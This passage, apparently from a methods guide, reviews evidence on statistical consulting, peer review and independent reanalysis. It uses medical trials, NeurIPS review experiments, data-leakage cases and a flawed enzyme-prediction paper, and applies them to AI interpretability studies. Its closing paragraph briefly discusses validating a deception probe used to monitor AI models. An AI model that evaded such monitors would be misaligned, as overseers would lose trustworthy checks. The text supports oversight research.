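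In *The incremental value of the contribution of a biostatistician*, Held, Steigmiller and colleagues (2022) compared 95 papers co-authored by at least one of 13 biostatisticians in Zurich with 95 papers from the same university and its hospitals that none of the 13 had co-authored. Both groups had the same mix of study types and publication years. Raters who could not see the authors' names scored each paper from 0 to 11 on how well it reported things like sample size, missing data and statistical methods. The papers with a biostatistician scored 1.60 points higher on average (95% interval 0.92 to 2.28), or about two thirds of a standard deviation.

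The biostatisticians may not have caused the difference. Better-resourced or more careful teams are probably more likely to have a statistician, and might have written better papers without one. Held and colleagues were concerned that the biostatisticians might have received the more complex projects, so they compared the two groups' citation counts. The medians were similar (8 and 9), but this is weak evidence that the groups were comparable, because citations are a poor measure of a project's complexity or a team's care.

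The score may also favour papers with a biostatistician, because the biostatisticians chose its items by consensus. But some of the comparison papers may have had a statistician from outside the group of 13, which would make the measured difference too small.

Another study looked at whether researchers used the right method, which bears more directly on whether their conclusions are sound. *A systematic review of cluster randomised trials in residential facilities* covers 73 reports of trials in homes for older people. These trials assign whole homes to a treatment, so residents of one home are not independent observations, just like prompts from one template. A statistician or similar specialist co-authored 51 of the reports. With such a co-author, the odds of accounting for clustering were 3.2 times as high in the analysis (95% interval 1.2 to 8.5) and 5.4 times as high in the sample size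 calculation (1.1 to 26.0). For example, if half the trials without a statistician had accounted for clustering in the analysis, an odds ratio of 3.2 would mean that about three quarters of those with one had done so.

The review also examined bias in how trials identified and recruited residents. This bias can arise when staff already know which treatment their home will receive and that knowledge affects whom they invite. The odds ratio for having a statistician was 1.4, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.8, so it is unclear whether statisticians helped. None of these ratios is adjusted for other differences between the teams.

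### Trials of statistical reviewers

Randomised trials avoid the problem that better teams may be more likely to work with statisticians, but they have tested statisticians as journal reviewers rather than as advisers during the research. The best-known trial, *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007), randomised 129 papers that the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* had sent for review. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers, and about half also went to a statistical reviewer. Separately, the journal suggested reporting checklists to the clinical reviewers of about half the papers.

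Two evaluators scored the first and final versions of each paper on 36 items worth 1 to 5 points each, without knowing which reviewers the paper had received. The main analysis included 115 papers. Scores rose by 4.5 and 4.7 points in the two groups without a statistical reviewer, and by 9.1 and 11.3 in the two groups with one. Cobo and colleagues estimated that having a statistical reviewer raised scores by 5.5 points, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 6.7.

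That interval appears to be too narrow. Cobo and colleagues put the standard deviation of the improvement at 6.4 points. With 55 papers in the groups with a statistical reviewer and 60 in the others, the standard error is

6.4 × √(1/55 + 1/60) ≈ 1.2.

The published interval therefore extends only one standard error on either side of the estimate. A 95% interval would run from about 3.2 to 7.8, which still excludes zero.

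The effect is real but modest, since 5.5 points is less than 4% of the scale's range. It may partly come from having a third reviewer, whatever that reviewer's expertise. Adding another clinical reviewer to the control papers would have separated the effect of statistical expertise from the effect of an extra reviewer.

The scores mostly measure how well authors report their research. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, explain that the original version of the scale assesses whether a paper describes the research clearly enough for readers to judge it, not whether the research is good. For example, the statistical reviewers in Cobo and colleagues' study raised the average score for study design by 0.41 points, although the authors had finished their research and could only describe the design better. A clearer description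 helps readers find faults but doesn't make the conclusion more likely to be true.

Bruce and colleagues searched for every randomised trial of ways to improve peer review in biomedicine and found only two that added a statistical reviewer. Both took place at *Medicina Clínica*, and the earlier one analysed only 43 of the 82 papers it had randomised. Together, the trials showed an improvement of 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.19 to 0.98). Two trials at one journal provide little evidence about other journals, and even less about other fields.

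Checklists seem to help less. In the 2007 trial, suggesting them to reviewers raised scores by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant, and nobody checked whether the reviewers had used them. Cobo, Cortés and colleagues' *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* was a second trial at the same journal, covering 92 papers. It tested a stronger version, an additional review based on reporting guidelines. A 2011 summary by the European Association of Science Editors, *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality*, describes the improvement as moderate. But when Bruce and colleagues combined the two trials, they found no improvement from checklists.

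EASE adds that authors struggled to meet high methodological standards so late in their research, which supports Fisher's point. It advises authors to consult the guidelines when they begin a study.

*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a more recent trial, also concentrated on reporting. It randomised 24 papers at *BMJ Open*, half of them to an extra check by a specialist in reporting guidelines. None of these trials tested whether early statistical advice leads to more accurate conclusions, which would matter most to someone planning a study. To find out, researchers would have to randomise projects before they began, then repeat the finished studies to see whether the results held up.

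### When journals and authors don't follow the advice

Many leading medical journals don't use statistical reviewers regularly. *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts* (Hardwicke and Goodman, 2020) surveyed 364 journals in 2017 and received usable answers from 107. Of these, 34% used statistical review for at most a tenth of their articles, and 23% used it for all of them. In a similar survey from 1998, 33% used it for all articles. Journals that use statistical review were probably more likely to respond, so its actual use may be lower.

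Editors who use statistical review think highly of it. At the 71 journals that used it for more than a tenth of articles, 73% of editors said it led to important changes at least half the time. Authors also seem to value it, since those in a survey presented at the Peer Review Congress thought the better quality was worth the effort of responding to statistical editors. These are opinions rather than measurements, though, and editors who find statistical review useful are the most likely to keep using it.

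Statistical advice improves research only if somebody acts on it. Hardwicke and Goodman describe a study of an emergency medicine journal where many errors that statistical reviewers had flagged still appeared in the published articles. Some authors ignored or disputed the comments, and others claimed to have fixed errors that they had not. Some comments never reached the authors. In each case, no editor followed up. The journal later changed its procedures to make these failures less likely.

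Statisticians who work directly with researchers can also face pressure to misreport results. Wang, Yan and Katz (2018), in *Researcher Requests for Inappropriate Analysis and Reporting*, contacted 522 consulting biostatisticians in the United States, and 390 gave sufficient answers. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: 4 unethical data requests researchers ask of biostatisticians* lists the four most common requests among those that at least 20% of respondents rated as most severe:

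- remove or alter data to support the hypothesis;
- interpret the findings according to what the researcher expected;
- leave out the fact that important data are missing;
- ignore violated assumptions when taking them into account would turn a positive result negative.

The 20% is the share of respondents who rated a request most severe, not the share who had received it. Shuster and Delcher (2019), in *A Wake-Up Call to Statistical Consultants*, infer from the survey that surprisingly many requests should have made consultants suspect misconduct. But the survey doesn't show how often consultants agreed to these requests, and Wang and colleagues call for more research on how consultants handle them. The survey is good evidence that having a statistician on a project doesn't guarantee an honest analysis, particularly if the researcher has the final say or pays for the work.

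### What a statistician may miss in AI research

None of these studies covers AI research, which seems to have no comparable trial or comparison of papers. The case for consulting statisticians on AI studies therefore rests on the medical evidence and on the mistakes AI researchers make. Any statistician would recognize some of these mistakes, such as treating related prompts as independent or ignoring an AI judge's error rates. Even basic advice could help, since Bean and colleagues found that few benchmarks used statistics to compare results.

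Other faults are hard to recognise without knowing how language models work. A spreadsheet with one row per token might contain 50,000 rows from only 200 replies. A statistician would know how to handle rows that aren't independent, but somebody has to explain that many of them come from the same reply.

Averaging activations over a prompt can also create a false difference. In most current language models, activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If every prompt begins with the same 400-token instruction, the activations for those 400 tokens will therefore be the same in both conditions. Suppose a probe gives each of these tokens a score of 0 and every later token a score of 1. A formal prompt with 150 further tokens has an average score of

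150 / (400 + 150) = 0.27,

while a casual prompt with 50 further tokens has an average of

50 / (400 + 50) = 0.11.

The probe gives every later token the same score, so the difference comes entirely from length. A statistician who receives only one average per prompt can't discover this, but one who hears how the researcher calculated the scores might well suggest leaving out the shared instruction.

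Some standard statistical habits can mislead here too. In many language models, the first token's activation is far larger than the others. A statistician who doesn't know this might delete it as a recording error, or leave it in an average that it dominates. A statistician used to laboratory experiments might suggest running each prompt ten times to measure the noise. But if the software always chooses the most probable next token, the ten replies will be nearly identical, and they won't show how much the result would change with different wording.

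Hardwicke and Goodman raise a similar concern about medical journals that choose statistical reviewers from an outside pool, who may not know the subject well enough. They note that an expert in the subject with enough quantitative training can also review the statistics. An AI team without such a person should take the statistician through one prompt from beginning to end, including the exact text that reached the model, its tokens, the activations the team kept and the final score.

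### Questions for a first meeting

The first meeting should take place before the main data collection. The team should bring pilot data, several complete prompts and replies, and an estimate of how much time and computing it can afford. Useful questions include:

1. Which comparison would answer our research question, and how large would the difference have to be to matter?
2. What counts as one independent observation: a token, a reply, a prompt, a template or a model?
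3. What should we randomise, and could we use matched pairs?
4. How many templates do we need, and how many prompts from each?
5. Which controls would reveal that the probe or AI judge is responding to something else, such as length?
6. How should we handle refusals, cut-off replies and failed runs?
7. How do we include the tool's own errors in the confidence interval?
8. Which choices must we fix before we compare the conditions?
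9. What result would let us claim that there is no meaningful difference?
10. Who decides if we disagree about the analysis, and will the statistician check the final draft?

The answer to the fourth question depends partly on how much time and money it takes to run prompts and write templates. Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and her pilot again suggests a correlation of 0.3 within templates. With two prompts per template, she needs about 510 prompts and 255 templates in each group. With 20 prompts per template, she needs about 2,630 prompts and 131 templates in each group. If running prompts takes little time and money but each good template takes her several minutes to write, the larger dataset may be more practical.

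## What does independent review catch, and what does it miss?

A statistician who helped to plan a study may share its blind spots, so somebody who had no part in it should also check the result. That person can do anything from reading the paper to repeating the whole experiment. In the study of formal and casual prompts, each kind of check would find different errors:

| What the reviewer does | Errors this can find | Errors this can miss |
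|---|---|---|
| Reads the paper | A missing text baseline, or a conclusion that goes beyond the results | Anything the paper leaves out, such as near-identical prompts in the training and test sets |
| Reruns the code on the same data | Numbers that don't match the paper, or unreported settings | A bug that gives the same wrong answer every time |
| Reanalyses the raw data | Duplicates, swapped labels, or a result that depends on one exclusion rule | A flaw in how the researcher collected the data, or invented data |
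| Repeats the study with new prompts | A chance result, or one that depends on her particular prompts | A design flaw that the repeat copies, such as longer formal prompts |
| Compares the results with outside knowledge | Results that contradict what experts already know | Errors about things that nobody knows yet |

Ordinary peer review consists mostly of the first.

### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure what reviewers notice is to plant errors in a paper. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in which Schroter and colleagues added nine major errors to each of three reports of randomised trials and asked 607 reviewers to assess them. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine on average. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which Godlee,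 Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper, and no reviewer found more than five.

Reviewers can miss even errors that are visible on the page. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript did not realise that its results failed to support its conclusions.

These counts may understate how many errors reviewers can find, because a reviewer who has found two fatal errors has little reason to look for a third. But reviewers also miss a lot in real papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

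Adding reviewers helps less when some errors are much easier to spot than others. Suppose a reviewer finds an average of 2.6 out of nine errors, or 29%. If all the errors were equally hard to spot and the reviewers worked independently, three reviewers would together find 1 − 0.71³ = 64%, or almost six errors. If instead 85% of reviewers noticed each of two obvious errors and only 13% noticed each of the other seven, one reviewer would still find 2.6 on average, but three would together find only about 4.4, because they would mostly find the same obvious errors.

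Training reviewers hasn't clearly helped either. Bruce and colleagues combined trials with 616 reviewers in total and found no improvement in report quality, although the confidence interval was wide. In one of these trials, reviewers spent just under two hours on each paper.

### Agreement between reviewers

Machine learning has better evidence on whether reviewers agree. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

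| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | about 51% |

About half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again. Much of this disagreement reflects taste. Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, to individual opinion. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the researchers who had overseen papers on which two committees disagreed, and in 48% of responses they called the paper borderline. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed.

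More agreement among reviewers would show that their judgments are reliable but not that they are valid, so it would not necessarily mean that they catch more errors. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references, even though both would be wrong.

Reviewers can also agree because they all miss the same flaw. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. Two of those reviews picked at random would both have missed it 97% of the time.

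### Errors that a paper doesn't show

Some errors are invisible to even the most careful reader. One of the most common is data leakage, in which a model's test score benefits from information that the model wouldn't have in the situation the researchers make claims about. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test examples also appear in the training data, and a model gets all of those right but only 60% of the rest. Its accuracy will be

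0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

Rerunning the code will give 72% accuracy again. Only somebody who searches the data for duplicates will discover that the model's accuracy on new examples is 60%.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected papers that reported leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. Their examples include a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 30 fields and 648 studies.

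These numbers don't show how common leakage is in general, because fields enter the list only when somebody has reported errors in them. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews they drew on examined only the papers' text, not their code or data.

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked the code themselves in one field, civil war prediction. Four papers in leading political science journals claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which can pass information from one to the other. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better in any of the four cases. According to the Princeton page, nobody could have caught any of these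 errors by reading the papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form with 21 questions on which researchers justify their claim that their work has no leakage. The form is meant to make leakage easier to find, but someone with access to the code and data still has to check the answers.

### Repeating human evaluations

Researchers who build systems that write or translate text often ask people to rate the output. The ReproHum project arranges for partner laboratories to repeat such evaluations (*ReproHum #0087-01*, 2024). Thomson and colleagues (2024) reported on attempts to reproduce experiments from five papers. Reiter, who took part in the project, writes in *Do a sanity check on your experiments* that every paper the project reproduced had problems such as code bugs or reporting errors.

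In one case, two systems had exactly the same score. The team found this suspicious and traced it to a bug in the code that prepared the systems' outputs for evaluation. A careful reader might have noticed the identical scores but couldn't have found the bug from the paper alone.

Five papers are too few to estimate an error rate, and an execution error doesn't always change the conclusion. But Reiter thinks the result is unsurprising, because even extensively tested commercial software is expected to have at least one bug in every 100 lines, and most research code gets no formal testing.

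### The enzyme predictions

Sometimes the data and code look sound, and only an expert in the subject can see that the results are wrong. *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained on 22 million enzymes from UniProt, a public database, to predict what enzymes do. Biologists describe an enzyme's function with a four-part code, in which the first number gives the broad type of reaction and the last is the most specific.

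In a test on about two million enzymes that the network had not seen in training, 97% of the predicted codes were correct, and the method found 95% of the correct codes. The team then used it to predict codes for 464 poorly understood proteins in the bacterium *E. coli*. They tested three of these proteins in the laboratory, and all three showed the predicted activity. *Nature Communications* published the paper.

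One of the three was a protein called YciO, which the network had given the same function as another protein, TsaC. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied YciO more than a decade earlier. Thomas (2025), in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, recounts that she knew the prediction was wrong, because *E. coli* can't survive without TsaC even when it produces extra YciO. She and her colleagues then checked the other predictions one by one. De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, give these results for 453 proteins:

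| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent with existing evidence | 245 (54%) |
| Correct but already in the database | 136 (30%) |
| Correct but less precise than the database entry | 27 (6%) |
| Correct and missing from the database | 3 (1%) |
| Impossible to confirm or refute | 42 (9%) |

Some of the errors are obvious to a specialist. The network predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* doesn't produce. It labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, although none of them resembles that family and experiments have shown that eight have a different function.

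The strength of the evidence varies across the 245. Published findings contradict 119 of the predictions. The team rejected the other 126 because the network had given the same specific function to several proteins. That is sometimes correct in bacteria, but the team's analysis of protein families indicated that most of these predictions were errors.

The test score did not reveal the problem because the test enzymes already had functions listed in the UniProt database, while biologists had not managed to explain the *E. coli* proteins. Most functions in UniProt are computer inferences from similar proteins, so the score partly measured agreement with other automatic methods.

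The laboratory tests were weak evidence too. Three successes out of three are compatible with a success rate as low as 29% (the lower end of a 95% interval). The tests also showed only that a protein can carry out a reaction in a test tube, not that it does so in the cell. YciO's activity was more than 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accept one of the three predictions, reject the one for YciO and consider the third uncertain.

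Luck played a large part in this discovery. If the original team had picked three other proteins for the laboratory, the person best placed to notice the errors might never have looked.

### Data that nobody else could check

In December 2024, a doctoral student at MIT posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It reported that a large company had given an AI tool to about a thousand materials scientists, who then discovered 44% more materials. Major newspapers covered it, and the Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu promoted it.

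Someone with expertise in materials science then took concerns about the paper to Acemoglu, who raised them with MIT. In 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It didn't publish the review's findings, citing student privacy law and its own policy, so it isn't clear from the public record whether the experiment took place.

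Critics found warning signs in the text, though not proof. Few companies employ so many scientists working on such different materials, and almost every measure gave a clear, statistically significant result. A leading economics journal was also reviewing the paper. Its reviewers had asked for revisions, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped its publication.

Rerunning the analysis wouldn't have shown whether the data were real, because code runs equally well on invented numbers. Reanalysing the data might have exposed odd patterns, but a reviewer would have had to trace the data to the company to establish that they were real.

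### AI assistance in review

AI tools could reduce the work of reviewing, and two large randomised studies have tested them at machine-learning conferences. In both studies, the distinction between better-written reviews and reviews that find more errors is important.

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half the reviews at the ICLR 2025 conference to receive automatic feedback. Among reviewers who received it, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, although the team had chosen these cases from reviews that adopted most of the suggestions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with feedback on at least one review and 30.8% for those without any, but the difference was not statistically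 significant.

The tool asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific, pointed out passages they had overlooked and flagged rude remarks. By design, it never suggested a new criticism. The study is therefore good evidence that feedback makes reviews clearer, but it doesn't show whether reviewers found more errors.

At ICML 2026, Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing. Reviews under the second policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the researchers overseeing the process rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The papers' scores and decisions barely differed between the policies.

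This comparison measured the effect of the rules rather than of actual use. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, so the effect of actual use could be larger than the measured difference. Perfect compliance would still not have shown whether AI helps to find errors, because even the second policy prohibited reviewers from asking a model for a paper's weaknesses.

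There are signs that AI assistance could help reviewers find errors. In the experiment where 78 of 79 human reviews missed the planted flaw, GPT-4, now an old model, could identify certain flaws. A proper test would plant errors in papers, randomise whether reviewers get AI assistance, and count both the errors they find and the false alarms they raise, since somebody has to check each false alarm.

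AI also produces papers that need this kind of checking. In the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) described tests of two systems that automate machine-learning research. The tests found evidence of data leakage and of selecting results after the fact. Conferences have accepted some papers written entirely by AI. If such papers contain leakage, an AI reviewer that reads only the text is likely to miss it for the same reason that human reviewers do.

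### What makes a review independent

A reviewer needs access to the raw data and code. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues could check the enzyme predictions because the original team had published them individually, and Noël's reanalysis of the evaluation-awareness studies also relied on released files. Access can still depend on the authors' goodwill. In *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), a ReproHum team repeated an evaluation of a tool that detects translation errors. The original paper described the experiment precisely, but the team still needed strong support from the original authors to finish. A team that relies on the authors' files and explanations may also repeat their mistakes.

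Reviewers must also be free to publish what they find, because an error may never become public if the authors can veto a report. NeurIPS 2021 kept the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors chose to release them, so another conference could receive the same paper without learning what the first reviewers had found.

It's hard to find a reviewer with no stake in the result, because the people who know enough to spot an error have often worked on the same question. De Crécy-Lagard's own earlier findings conflicted with the YciO prediction, so she wasn't neutral. Her team's review is credible mainly because it lists a verdict for every protein, which other biologists can check. When authors choose or pay a reviewer, disclosing the relationship also makes the review more credible, but less so than publishing the evidence.

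Independent reviewers also need to know the subject. A reviewer who knew only machine learning might not have known that *E. coli* makes no mycothiol, even with full access and no conflict of interest.

### Cost and delay

Reiter estimates that spending an hour or two, about as long as an ordinary review takes, looking at random data, outputs and evaluation results will reveal many problems. An expert who picked five of the enzyme predictions at random would have had a 98% chance of including at least one that existing evidence contradicts (1 − 0.46⁵). One such error would have justified checking the rest before publication, but the full review appeared 20 months after the original paper.

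Having more reviewers read each paper is less clearly worth the effort. At NeurIPS 2021, sending a tenth of the papers to a second committee increased the workload by about 10%, so sending every paper would roughly double it. The second committee would find some additional flaws, but none that appear only in the code. The ICLR feedback tool cost only about 50 cents per review, but it didn't check papers for errors.

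Reviewers also get little reward for checking thoroughly. Thomas notes that the enzyme paper had 22,000 views and that the preprint correcting it received only a fraction of the attention. Journals and funders who want more of this work will probably have to pay for it.

Review should be more thorough when more depends on the result. For a small exploratory study, having a colleague read the code and a sample of the prompts may be enough. If a company plans to rely on a deception probe to monitor its models, outsiders should reanalyse the raw activations and test the probe on new cases they write and label themselves. This could delay the probe's use by weeks or months, during which the company may have to rely on a weaker safeguard. As a compromise, the company could use the probe provisionally and keep all existing safeguards until the review is complete.
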